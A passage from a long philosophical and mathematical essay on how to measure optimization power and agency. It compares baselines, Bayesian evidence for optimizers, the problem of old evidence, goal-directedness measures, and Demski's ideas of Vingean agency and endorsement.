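For a rocket that brings samples back to Earth, he considers several baselines. One gives the samples an equal chance of ending up anywhere in a region of space containing both planets. Another treats all outcomes that release the same amount of energy from the fuel as equally likely. A third allows only orbits that have that much energy and pass through the launch site. He concludes that there isn't always a clear, objective way to measure optimization, because the measure depends on the baseline you choose. He adds that the more you assume you know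 about the system, the less surprising its result will be. This isn't true of all knowledge. In the tidying robot example, learning that nobody else would have tidied the room makes the tidy room more surprising.

The participant who said that counterfactuals exist in the mind called finding the default distribution "the entire problem, basically". Picking up a bottle of water is trivial when there is one beside you, but extremely hard if you have to assemble it from a uniform soup of particles. A default distribution can reflect this difference only if its author already knows what makes some tasks easier than others, which is close to what the score was supposed to measure. The participant still expected a correct default to exist, and thought it would depend on both the world and somebody's model of it.

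The charge of circularity is a little too strong for the tidying robot. An experimenter can count how many rooms end up tidy without any theory of what makes tidying hard, although she has to decide which rooms to count. The commenter who used the laws of physics to argue that every measure needs a prior also recommended keeping careful track of which prior is used. It might describe what would happen with no optimizer, or be a fixed distribution over what could stand in the optimizer's place. If MacDermott reports 11 bits relative to his room on ordinary days, others can check his figure and compare it with the figure for another robot tested in the same way. A perfect predictor could check it too, but it could not work out from its knowledge of the room which days to call ordinary.

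## Which state of knowledge should the measure hold fixed?

A score of 11 bits for a tidy room means little until somebody states the assumptions behind the baseline, such as which days count as ordinary. There may be no single right state of knowledge to hold fixed, because people may want the score to detect an optimizer, to compare two optimizers, or to predict what an optimizer will do next. A state of knowledge that makes the score useful for one of these purposes can make it useless for another.

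### Detecting an optimizer

*Measuring Optimization Power* offers the score as an ingredient for Bayesian updating, the standard method of revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The method is easiest to follow in its odds form, which Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, uses to study how evidence supports scientific theories. Let H be the hypothesis that an optimizer is at work, E the outcome, and C everything else the observer knows:

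odds(H | E, C) = odds(H | C) × P(E | H, C) / P(E | not H, C)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the outcome with an optimizer divided by its probability without one. A ratio of 8, or 3 bits of evidence, multiplies the odds of an optimizer by 8, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

Optimization power leaves out the numerator of this fraction and replaces the denominator with a tail probability, the chance of E or anything better. This flaw is behind the reader's objection about optimizers that always reach at least 100 bits. If one of them is at work, a 10-bit outcome has probability 0, so the likelihood ratio is 0 and the outcome rules out such an optimizer.

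The case holds even if optimizers don't always pass 100 bits. Suppose one optimizer in a million lands between 10 and 11 bits, while the rest pass 100. Chance lands between 10 and 11 bits with probability 1/1,024 − 1/2,048 = 1/2,048. The likelihood ratio is 2,048/1,000,000, or about 0.002, so a result in that range lowers the odds of an optimizer by a factor of nearly 500.

A simple kind of optimizer shows how the evidence depends on strength. It draws N options at random from the baseline and keeps the best. Let T be the tail probability of the result. Any of the N options could be the one that landed there, and the other N − 1 all have to be worse, so the likelihood ratio is N(1 − T)^(N−1). For a 10-bit outcome, T is 1/1,024:

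| Options the optimizer chooses from | Likelihood ratio | Evidence for the optimizer, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 377 | 8.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | −0.8 |
| 100,000 | 4 × 10⁻³⁸ | −124 |

A result that scores 10 bits is good evidence for an optimizer that chooses from a thousand options, but overwhelming evidence against one that chooses from a hundred thousand, which would almost certainly have done better. Even in the best case, the result provides less than 10 bits of evidence for an optimizer.

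The objecting reader guessed that the score would work if an optimizer were as likely to exert any number of bits as any other, which is nearly right. Suppose an optimizer is equally likely to land in any of 128 bands, each one bit wide. A chance outcome lands between k and k + 1 bits with probability 1/2^(k+1), so the likelihood ratio is 2^(k+1)/128, which is k − 6 bits of evidence for an optimizer. Each extra bit of score adds a bit of evidence, but because six bits are always subtracted, outcomes in the lowest six bands are evidence against an optimizer.

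The likelihood ratio isn't enough by itself either. Howson imagines 100 tosses of a fair-looking coin and a hypothesis that states the exact frequency of heads observed and adds that most of the moon is made of green cheese. Because it predicts the frequency perfectly, its likelihood ratio against the fair-coin hypothesis is huge, but nobody should believe it. The hypothesis that a mind wanted precisely this arrangement of gravel on the driveway is of the same type. Prior odds also matter for less absurd hypotheses. If one room in 10,000 contains a robot that chooses from a thousand options, a 10-bit result raises the probability of a robot only to about 4%.

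To detect an optimizer, an observer should hold fixed everything she knows except the outcome and whether an optimizer is present. If she knows the cleaner comes on Fridays, that belongs in C, because a tidy room on a Friday is poor evidence for a robot. An observer who leaves it out will raise false alarms.

### Evidence the observer already has

A perfect predictor can't easily set aside its knowledge of the outcome, since it had that knowledge all along. Philosophers of science face a similar difficulty, the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. The comparison with optimization power is this report's own.

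Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, quotes Glymour's argument. Scientists often support new theories with facts that everyone already knew. In 1915 Einstein supported general relativity with a slow shift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century before. They had measured an unexplained shift of about 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5, and Einstein's theory gave 43. But if E is already certain, then P(E) = 1, and P(E | H) = 1 as well, so

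P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E) = P(H)

On this calculation, the shift gave Einstein's theory no support, which is absurd. The perfect predictor's 0 bits arise the same way, because it is already certain of the beans. Its likelihood ratio for a gardener is 1/1, which is also 0 bits of evidence.

Garber separates two questions. The first, a historical one, is how Einstein's confidence could rise when he considered a fact he already knew. The second is why that fact is still good evidence today, when it no longer changes anyone's mind. Only the second has a counterpart for Laplace's intelligence, which never changes its mind. It doesn't need to detect the gardener, but we might still ask it whether the beans are evidence of one.

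Garber's own solution to the historical question is that Einstein learned that his theory implied the shift. An observer who has a checkers program's code but hasn't run it can learn in the same way, so the solution also applies to her. It doesn't apply to a perfect predictor, which already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Howson rejects the solution even for Einstein, because physicists took the shift itself to be the evidence, not a mathematical fact about it.

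Another answer uses the beliefs people held before they learned the fact. This suits Altair's walker, who can score the suburban houses with the beliefs she held at the bottom of the hill. It does less well when the hypothesis arrives after the evidence. In an example from Climenhaga (2023), in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief*, a man named Clark draws a white ball from an urn of three balls and puts it back. Only then does he learn that a coin toss had chosen the urn from two, one with a single white ball and the other with two. He correctly works out that the probability of the urn with two white balls is

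(1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3

But Clark never assigned a probability of 2/3 to drawing white from that urn. Before the draw he had never thought of the two urns, and afterwards he was certain of white. A walker who first hears of tidying robots after she finds a tidy room is in the same position. We can compute a score from her earlier beliefs, because it needs only her expectations without a robot, but we can't compute a likelihood ratio from them.

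Climenhaga then gives a case with no earlier time to go back to. A baby called Ernest comes out of an urn holding a white ball, and this is the first thing he ever learns. Years later he hears about the coin toss and the two urns. He can do Clark's calculation, although he has never been in doubt about the ball. The perfect predictor, like Ernest with the ball, has never been in doubt about any fact, so going back to its earlier beliefs gives 0 bits again.

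One could instead ask what the observer would believe if she didn't know the fact. Garber calls this the "counterfactual gambit" and thinks some version of it can explain why old evidence is still good evidence, though he grants that someone must specify what her other probabilities would have been. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, objects that there are several ways to fill in those beliefs, and Howson adds that some facts are too entangled with the rest of what a person knows to remove cleanly. For a perfect predictor in a deterministic world, every fact is entangled. If it forgets the beans but remembers the garden in June, it can work out the beans again. It would also have to forget the gardener, or enough about her that it could no longer work out what happens in July. Demski doubts that anyone can define this kind of forgetting in general.

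A starting prior does better. Philosophers call it an ur-prior, and Meacham describes several ways to understand it, including as the beliefs a person should have with no evidence and as her standards for judging evidence. At any moment, her beliefs should equal the ur-prior conditional on all the evidence she has. To set some evidence aside, she goes back to the ur-prior and conditions on the rest. Applied to optimization, with u for the ur-prior and K for the facts the measure holds fixed, this gives:

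OP(x) = −log₂ u(outcomes at least as good as x | K)

A perfect predictor can calculate this number without pretending to be ignorant. The number also avoids the division by 0 in Altair's reply to Baker, because a starting prior can assign a positive probability to a world without optimizers.

Climenhaga goes further and holds that the probability of A given B is the degree to which B supports A, rather than anybody's belief. It is the same whoever knows B and whenever they learned it. Howson's version of Bayesian reasoning likewise makes every probability relative to specified information. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) attributes the old-evidence problem to a misunderstanding of Bayesian analysis. It uses the example of a lottery that John has won. If there were a million tickets, a fair draw gave John's ticket one chance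 in a million, and this doesn't change when everyone hears that he won.

If Climenhaga is right, line 2 of the objection is false, because P is not a set of beliefs. Suppose white ranks above black. Given only that a coin chose between the two urns, a white ball has probability 1/2 and scores 1 bit, whether the observer is Ernest, a stranger or Laplace's intelligence.

A starting prior provides a way to set knowledge aside, but it doesn't determine how much to set aside, so the score still depends on K. If K includes which urn it was, and it was the one with two white balls, the score is 0.58 bits. If K also includes where the hand will go, the score is 0. If K contains hardly anything, the room scores higher just for obeying the laws of physics.

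Mercury's case is also simpler because physicists had only one serious rival to general relativity at the time, and it made a definite prediction. Howson can therefore estimate the probability of the shift if general relativity is false. "There is no gardener" allows for weeds, a neighbour, a drought or a car park, and the prior has to divide its probability among them. The score also requires more than a test of Einstein's theory does, since it depends on the probability of every outcome better than the one that occurred.

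### Comparing optimizers

For comparison, the important thing is to score both optimizers against the same baseline. Suppose eleven things are on the floor again, and one robot puts away eight while another puts away five. The sizes of their scores depend heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Eight things | Five things |
|---|---|---|
| The chance halves with each further thing put away | 8 bits | 5 bits |
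| Every number from 0 to 11 is equally likely | 1.58 bits | 0.78 bits |
| The owner always puts away at least eight | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The better result never scores lower, because every outcome at least as good as eight is also at least as good as five. So within one task, people who agree on the ordering can agree on which robot did better even if they know different things. They need to agree on a baseline only to say how much better it did, or to compare results across tasks, such as tidying a room and winning a game of chess.

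All-in beliefs make even the simple comparison unreliable, because the observer may know more about one robot than the other. If she is 99% sure that the first robot will put away at least eight things, its result scores 0.014 bits. If she thinks the second is nearly broken, with one chance in 16 of putting away five, its result scores 4 bits, so the worse robot scores far higher. This happens because, as Altair remarks, an outcome is less surprising the more one assumes is known about the system. The comparison should therefore assume the same amount about both systems.

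An observer could follow the rule by going back to what she believed before she met either robot. The date of her beliefs matters because, if a passenger learns four of the ten junctions between two drives, the second driver's arrival scores 9.51 bits instead of 15.85. She should score both drivers using her beliefs from before the first drive. Another passenger with different beliefs may still get different figures.

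A group could instead use either the facts that every member knows or all the members' facts combined. Suppose one passenger knows only the first four junctions and another knows only the last four. They both know none of the same junctions, so an arrival scores 15.85 bits relative to the facts they share. If they combine their knowledge, only two junctions remain uncertain and the arrival scores 3.17 bits. Either figure allows a fair comparison between drivers, but both change when the passengers study the map.

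Sharing facts isn't enough if people draw different conclusions from them. *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (2025) describes a group as interpreting evidence in the same way if a single ur-prior could have produced all its members' beliefs. Checking the members two at a time doesn't always reveal whether there is one. Take three people's views about a room without a robot:

- Ann has ruled out "tidy" and thinks "messy" twice as likely as "half-tidy".
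- Ben has ruled out "messy" and thinks "half-tidy" twice as likely as "tidy".
- Cara has ruled out "half-tidy" and thinks "tidy" twice as likely as "messy".

Any two of them would agree if they accepted each other's evidence, because only one possibility would be left. But a common ur-prior would have to make "messy" eight times as likely as itself. (Between them they have ruled out everything, so at least one of them is mistaken.)

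The remaining option is to stipulate a reference and ignore what anyone actually expects. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) do this for behaviour rather than outcomes in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their reference system chooses among its available actions with equal probability. They ask how much better one can predict the real system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by supposing that it acts like the reference.

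Their example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right, with equal chances, and runs towards it 80% of the time. They don't assume that a mouse with a goal is perfect. For every level of success, they consider the most random behaviour that achieves it, which here means running towards the cheese with some fixed probability m. The measure is the average gain in log probability over random behaviour, using whichever m predicts best. For this mouse m is 0.8, and in bits the calculation is:

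0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − log₂ ½ = −0.72 + 1 = 0.28 bits

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make the result 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese gets 1 bit, or 0.69 in their units. A friend who always takes the one right turn at each of ten three-way junctions would get 10 × log₂ 3, the familiar 15.85 bits.

This is an average log likelihood ratio, so it supplies what the tail probability lacked. MacDermott and colleagues interpret it as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. Unlike optimization power, it also gives 1 bit to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because the goal predicts that mouse's behaviour just as well in reverse. They note that one could add a minus sign for such cases.

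They also tested the measure in a simulated world, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top edge and gusts of wind that push the agent towards it. As they made the agent's choices more random, its score fell towards 0. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score of the best possible behaviour fell, because more ways of behaving now did well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. When they instead used the method to find the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so its behaviour fitted a goal of reaching only those.

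A perfect predictor gets the same figures for the mouse, because the 50% for random behaviour doesn't represent the predictor's own uncertainty. It must still consider both positions of the cheese, although it knows which one is real. If it considers only the real position, on the left, a mouse that always runs left gets 1 bit, but the same mouse gets 0 bits when it considers both positions.

The score also depends on which variables are measured. Recording each turn at a three-way junction only as "left" or "not left" lowers the most a single junction can contribute from 1.58 bits to 1. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little. A low score may mean only that nobody measured the variable the system optimizes.

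Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, the score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. In one of their examples, a maze contains no cheese, so every path is equally good and random wandering looks the same as a search for cheese. The measure gives 0 there, and they object that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get. This is not much of a problem if the score measures evidence, because a maze without cheese provides none.

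Their argument about granularity is stronger. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. Optimization power has the same problem, since somebody has to choose the ordering of outcomes. But the argument shows that the number depends on how the goal is described, not that people who adopt the same description will disagree.

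Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, defend a broader kind of relativity. They argue that one can judge whether a system is an agent only after making four commitments, which together form a reference frame:

- where the system ends and its surroundings begin
- which causal variables to use in deciding whether it is the source of its own actions
- what makes the pursuit of a goal meaningful
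- which changes in behaviour count as adapting

Without the third commitment, for example, a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could count as pursuing the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and leave open how to choose one, though they suggest that frames that predict or explain well might be preferable. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and a proof to later work.

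None of the four commitments concerns what the observer knows. Laplace's intelligence could adopt any frame, just as it could give a train's speed relative to the platform or to another train. So even if Abel and colleagues are right that agency is relative to a frame, it need not disappear when ignorance does. "Arbitrary" also seems too strong when the frame is chosen for a purpose. Someone choosing between two thermostats, for example, has good reason to draw the boundary around the device she can buy.

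The reference can also be perfect rather than random behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) scores language models that navigate grids by how often they choose an optimal move and how far their choices diverge from the optimal policy. The models were less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more obstacles. Comparison with perfect behaviour shows how much a model could still improve, but it requires knowing the best move, which is feasible on a small grid but not in chess. It also scores a flawless trip across an empty grid the same as one through a labyrinth, whereas a random reference can give the labyrinth trip a higher score.

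### Predicting what an optimizer will do

A forecaster should use everything she knows, even though beliefs formed that way ruin a comparison. If the passenger has good reason to be 99% sure that her friend will reach the airport, she should rely on that estimate when she books a flight. If he arrives, her score of 0.014 bits reflects a good forecast, and a high score would show that she had misjudged him.

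She may still want a fixed baseline for stating the forecast. The machine described earlier searches 2¹⁰⁰ designs and always finds one of the best 2²⁰. An observer who knows its record can predict that its next design will score at least 80 bits against a baseline that treats all designs as equally likely. She uses the baseline to state how good the result will be, but her confidence in the prediction comes from everything she knows. If she also used everything she knows as the baseline, she could predict only that the next result would be about as good as she expected.

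*Measuring Optimization Power* describes how to get such a forecast for an unfamiliar mind. The observer uses part of her evidence to infer what the mind wants and part to infer how powerful it is, then uses both conclusions to predict what happens next. Yudkowsky compares this to a business that must earn more than it spends, because the gain in predictive accuracy has to outweigh the assumptions the observer makes.

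The calculation is the same as for the string of 30 coin flips, except that the observer also has to describe the mind's power. Suppose a driver could be heading for any of 59,049 equally likely destinations. The observer needs 15.85 bits to specify one as his goal and another 6.64 to specify his success rate to the nearest per cent. If the rate is 99%, each arrival saves her about 15.84 bits, so after two arrivals she has a net saving of about 9 bits.

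These savings continue only while conditions stay similar. MacDermott and colleagues caution that a goal can predict a system's behaviour well in familiar situations only because it coincides with the real goal there. For example, an observer may predict a driver's trips well by assuming he is going to the airport when he is really going to the hotel next door. However many bits that assumption has saved her, she needs evidence from trips where the two goals would take him to different places before she can predict where he will go if the hotel moves.

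### The candidates compared

The main options differ in what they let an observer do:

| State of knowledge | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| All-in beliefs | The best available forecast | The strength of a familiar optimizer; a perfect predictor always gets 0 bits |
| The observer's earlier beliefs | The surprise that alerts her to an unknown optimizer | Agreement between observers; a perfect predictor was never in doubt |
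| Beliefs she would have had without the fact | A way to judge evidence she has always had | A definite answer, since someone must decide what else she forgets |
| A starting prior plus chosen facts | A score that a perfect predictor can calculate too | Independence from the choice of prior and facts |
| A group's shared knowledge | Fair comparisons within the group | Stability, because the score changes as the group learns |
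| Random behaviour, by stipulation | Comparisons that don't depend on anyone's expectations | Realism, and independence from the choice of variables |
| Optimal behaviour, by stipulation | The distance left to perfection | The difficulty of the task, and any use where nobody knows the best move |

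## Can agency be defined by what the observer does not know?

A perfect predictor gets useful scores only when somebody supplies a baseline that leaves out part of what the predictor knows. Abram Demski has described a kind of agency that doesn't need such a baseline. This agency consists partly in the observer knowing less than the agent, and Demski accepts that it disappears for an observer who knows enough. He drops, for this kind of agency, the counterpart of line 5 in the objection, the premise that the amount is the same whoever measures it.

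### Agency that fades as the observer learns

Demski set out the idea in 2022 with two characters, Alice and Bob. Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He may dislike her goals, but he expects her to pursue them at least as well as the best plan he can think of would. He can't predict her actions, because she may see something better than anything he has thought of. He can only work out what would be good or bad for her goals and expect the good. Demski calls this Vingean agency, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than oneself.

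Unpredictability alone isn't enough to define agency. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that if you could foresee exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as it does by making the same moves. So a much better player has to be unpredictable. But a program may also surprise people while being less competent than they are overall, because it searches among strategies that humans handle badly.

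A recent definition uses ignorance without requiring skill. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) sets three conditions on an action A, two of which are:

H(A | S) > 0 and I(A; S′ | S) > 0

Agency here has three conditions, defined using the available state S, the action A and the state that follows, S′. S must not fully determine A, A must change what happens next beyond what S already predicts, and predicting forwards and predicting backwards must leave different amounts of uncertainty. If S contains everything a perfect predictor knows about a deterministic world, the remaining uncertainty about the action, H(A | S), is 0. The mutual information between A and S′ given S can't exceed that entropy, so it is also 0, and nothing has agency. A valve that opens or shuts whenever a radioactive atom decays can meet the first two conditions, although it isn't trying to do anything.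 Bob's view of Alice is more demanding, because he also expects her actions to serve her goals.

People usually think of an agent as having beliefs as well as goals, yet Bob has little use for Alice's beliefs. Suppose she wants some cheese, and he thinks there is a 30% chance that it is on the left. If she knows where it is, then as far as he can tell there is a 30% chance that she is certain of "left" and a 70% chance that she is certain of "right". His average estimate of her probability for "left" is

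0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

which is his own probability. If she turns left, he can conclude that the cheese is probably there, without keeping a separate record of what she thinks.

One reader doubted this and gave an example in which Alice has just invented general relativity. Bob, a mediocre physicist, knows she believes that space and time are relative, but he doesn't understand what this means and must keep using Newton's physics. Demski replied that Bob can believe the same sentence without understanding it, much as a driver can believe that wrenches are sometimes useful without knowing which one the mechanic will pick up. Demski was less sure about a case in which Alice covers a whiteboard with symbols that Bob can't even divide into equations. Bob might then need special rules to predict what she writes, ones that don't come from his own view of what would be best to write.

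Alice's Vingean agency decreases as Bob's knowledge overtakes hers. Demski describes a spectrum, with an Alice who knows everything Bob knows at one end and an Alice so simple that Bob can predict her completely at the other. In between, each knows things the other doesn't, and Bob can use Alice's beliefs to predict what she will do. If he has seen somebody lock the door to the left-hand corridor and she hasn't, he can expect her to walk up to it and turn back. Kosoy made a similar point in her reply to Demski, that another agent's beliefs can differ predictably from yours if you have seen evidence that it hasn't, though it may have worked out the same thing some other way.

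Much of the mathematics of rational choice treats the agent as predictable. Leonard Savage, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, among others, proved that if an agent's choices satisfy certain consistency conditions, the agent acts as though it were maximizing the average value of a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. In Savage's version, the choices also reveal the agent's probabilities. These theorems take all the agent's choices as given, including choices between options that nobody will ever offer it. Demski observes that anyone who had this information could predict every decision, so the theorems don't cover Vingean agency.

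Another reader asked why the fading should be a problem. You can predict that a helium balloon will rise by using density and Archimedes' principle, or by calculating the motion of every molecule, and nobody thinks the second method discredits the first. Demski replied that he was worried about a gap between theories. Expected utility theory, the best-developed account of agency, makes no empirical predictions and has no clear connection to optimization. He compared this to studying a balloon atom by atom and having a separate idea of temperature, with no way to connect the two because the theory of atoms left out uncertainty.

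### Endorsement

In *Meaning and Agency*, published in December 2023, Demski makes the idea precise with a relation he calls endorsement. An observer endorses a process if she would adopt its conclusions as her own on learning them. Alice is now the observer, with probabilities P₁, and Bob has probabilities P₂. She endorses his belief about X if

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p

So if she learned only that Bob gives X a probability of p, she would give it p as well. The quotation marks are there because Bob's opinion is, to Alice, a fact about the world, like the position of a needle on a dial, and treating it as a belief about X is an extra step.

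Demski's example is a coin toss. Alice and Bob both start at 50%, and then Bob looks at the coin and becomes nearly certain how it landed. Alice hasn't looked, but she knows that his beliefs now depend on the coin, so she endorses them. She doesn't have to think that he is infallible. If he glances at the coin in poor light, is right nine times in ten and reports 90% for whichever side he thinks he saw, then on hearing "90% heads" her probability of heads is

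(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and she endorses him. If he reports 99% after the same glance, she still moves only to 90%, so she learns from him without endorsing him.

Choices need their own definition. Suppose a prize is behind one of three numbered doors. Bob's average estimate of the number could be 2 because he is sure of door 2 or because he has no idea. Demski therefore asks whether Alice would copy Bob's choice. Let C₁ and C₂ be the ways in which Alice and Bob choose from a set of actions A, and let U be the utility function that Bob may be pursuing. Alice control-endorses Bob if

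C₁(A | "C₂(A) = a") = a

where U is the goal in both choices. She doesn't have to share Bob's goal. She only has to ask what she would do if she wanted U and knew what he had chosen. If she would do the same, she sees him as an agent pursuing U. Demski offers this as a formal picture of the intentional stance, Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

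Alice doesn't have to choose perfectly. An earlier version of the essay assumed that she always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Demski dropped this assumption because it gives her unlimited computing power, which would make it harder for her to recognize agents with less.

The baseline here can be Alice's actual beliefs, so she doesn't have to forget Bob, as she would to make his success improbable. What matters is how his choice would change her mind. Suppose she thinks the three doors are equally likely, and that when Bob is wrong he is equally likely to pick either of the other two:

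| Her confidence that Bob will pick the right door | All-in score if he does, in bits | Her probability for his door once she hears his choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.58 | 1/3 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 80% |
| 99% | 0.014 | 99% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

As her confidence in Bob grows, the all-in score falls towards 0, but she has more reason to copy him. In the top row, she learns nothing from his choice, so she has no reason to copy him.

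Endorsement is only a yes or a no, and Alice endorses Bob at 80% as well as at 99%. To rank agents, Demski uses conditional endorsement. Suppose Bob is right 80% of the time and Carol 95%, and their errors are independent. If Bob picks door 1 and Carol picks door 2, the three doors have these relative weights:

- Door 1: 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.02
- Door 2: 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095
- Door 3: 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025

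Door 2 therefore has a probability of about 81%, and door 1 about 17%. Alice still endorses Carol after hearing Bob's choice, but she stops endorsing Bob after hearing Carol's, so Carol ranks higher.

### What a perfect predictor endorses

Demski doesn't work out what Laplace's intelligence would endorse, so the following reasoning is this report's own. Suppose the prize is behind door 2, and the predictor is certain of this and of which door Bob will pick. The predictor learns nothing new from hearing Bob's choice, so its own best choice is still door 2. It endorses Bob if and only if he picks door 2.

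In general, a perfect predictor endorses a choice only if no other available choice would in fact have been better. How Bob arrived at his choice makes no difference. If a stone rolls down a slope and comes to rest against door 2, the predictor endorses the stone's choice too. The definition applies even if a stone doesn't choose anything, because it starts from an ordinary fact about the world, such as where a stone comes to rest, and lets the observer interpret that fact as a choice.

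The same applies to beliefs. The predictor gives X a probability of 1 or 0, so it endorses an opinion about X only if that opinion is both certain and correct. If it rains, the predictor endorses the opinion of someone who was certain of rain only because his knee hurt, but not that of a careful forecaster who gave rain a 90% chance.

Over a hundred rounds with three doors, a Bob who is right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of a perfect run (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366), so if the predictor treats the whole run as a single choice, it will probably not endorse him. If it judges each round separately, it endorses him in about 99 rounds and the stone in about 33. Those frequencies show Bob's skill, but the predictor could have found them by counting prizes, so endorsement adds no information.

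Unlike the all-in score, the predictor's endorsements distinguish success from failure, but not skill from luck. They are also too easy to get if the goal is left open. Some utility function ranks the stone's exact resting place above every other, so the predictor endorses the stone as pursuing that place.

The predictor could ask what it would choose if Bob had picked door 3. It gives that pick a probability of 0, but on Hájek's view of conditional probability the question can still have an answer. The answer depends on what else changes. If the prize stays where it is, the predictor still chooses door 2 instead of copying Bob. If the predictor reasons that Bob would have picked door 3 only if he had seen the prize there, it copies him. It still doesn't copy the stone, because the stone would have rolled the same way wherever the prize was. So a perfect predictor can use endorsement to recognize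 skill, but only with the same kind of counterfactual that let it distinguish the friend who knew the city from the car that replayed a list of turns.

### Agents weaker than the observer

Ordinary observers face a milder version of the perfect-predictor problem. A reader of *Meaning and Agency* pointed out that if Alice plays chess better than Bob, she won't endorse his moves, even if Carol, who plays worse, would. Altair objected that children are very much agents, even though he is more competent than they are at everything.

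Demski replied that children surprise him often enough, in pursuit of their own goals, to satisfy the definition in many cases. When they don't, he said, the observer can judge them from a more limited viewpoint, with less time, memory or data than she really has. He had already suggested this for ants in 2022. He understands how ants find the food in his house, so they have very little Vingean agency relative to him, but he can easily imagine not understanding it. He also usually doesn't model the details and just assumes that the ants will find the food.

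Another commenter suggested describing the actions differently. An adult can pick up a toy better than a small child who struggles with it. But if the adult had to choose the angle of each of the child's joints, the force in each muscle, or the timing of each nerve impulse, they would do far worse than the child. At this level of detail, nearly everyone should endorse the child.

The replies work, but they make whether something counts as an agent depend on how limited a viewpoint the observer takes. Suppose a mother has hidden a present in one of eight cupboards, and her son, who has overheard a few hints, finds the right one 60% of the time. She knows where it is, so, like the predictor, she endorses only his correct guesses. For someone who doesn't know, the son's choice of a cupboard raises the probability that the present is there from 12.5% to 60%, so he counts as an agent. But a compass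 is just as worth copying for someone lost in fog who wants to walk north. Demski has suggested that agency in general might be Vingean agency from some perspective, which would make the compass needle an agent whose goal is to point north.

Altair interprets endorsement as presupposing a process that has beliefs and takes actions, which would exclude the compass. This doesn't help define agency, because an observer would then have to know that something was an agent before asking whether she endorsed it.

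### Judging from the prior

Demski also proposes that the observer should judge from her starting prior rather than her current beliefs. The proposal comes from updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that an agent following this theory uses its prior beliefs to choose the best policy, which is a way of matching actions to observations. Under more familiar theories, the agent chooses the best action given its current beliefs.

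A standard case for the theory appears in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*. Omega, a being that can predict you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid up after heads. Once you have seen heads, paying is a pure loss. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth

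½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

Suppose Bob pays after heads. Alice would copy him if she judged from her prior, but not if she judged from what she knows now, including the result of the toss. An observer who holds her viewpoint fixed will therefore see more agency in someone who acts on the prior than in someone who changes policy with each new fact. Demski takes this as a reason for Alice to use her own prior as P₁.

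The same approach helps a perfect predictor. Starting from a prior that makes the prize equally likely to be behind any door, it can endorse a Bob who is right 80% of the time and has no reason to copy the stone. This again combines a starting prior with chosen facts, but uses endorsement instead of the score. Somebody still has to choose the prior and the facts.

The choice is worse than arbitrary for observers with limited computing power, whose priors Demski and colleagues call "terrible". They use a model of reasoning called logical induction, in which an agent gradually improves its beliefs about questions it can't yet compute, such as a distant digit of pi. The agent's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has done so little computation, so judgements based on them mean very little. A chess spectator who went back to the beliefs she held before thinking about the game might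 not endorse even Kasparov.

Demski and colleagues want such an agent to behave as though it had updated whenever that is to its advantage. They illustrate this by changing Omega's game so that the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and you can watch some practice tosses. If Omega considers only what you would do after the practice tosses you actually saw, you should learn from them and pay as long as you think the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay as you would with a fair coin. Which evidence to ignore therefore depends on how the game is set up. They don't yet have a general rule for agents with limited computing power, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking.

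Observers can also revise the prior itself. A commenter under *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* who helped develop this idea says observers might do so because they become aware of new possibilities or because they reflect on the principles for choosing a prior. Revising the prior would help an observer who had never heard of tidying robots, but her judgments about what is an agent would then change with her philosophy.

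### An expert on another expert's mistakes

Demski hoped that conditional endorsement would put agents in a partial order. A partial order must be transitive, so if Alice ranks Z above Y and Y above X, she must also rank Z above X. He said he hadn't checked this, and a commenter found a counterexample.

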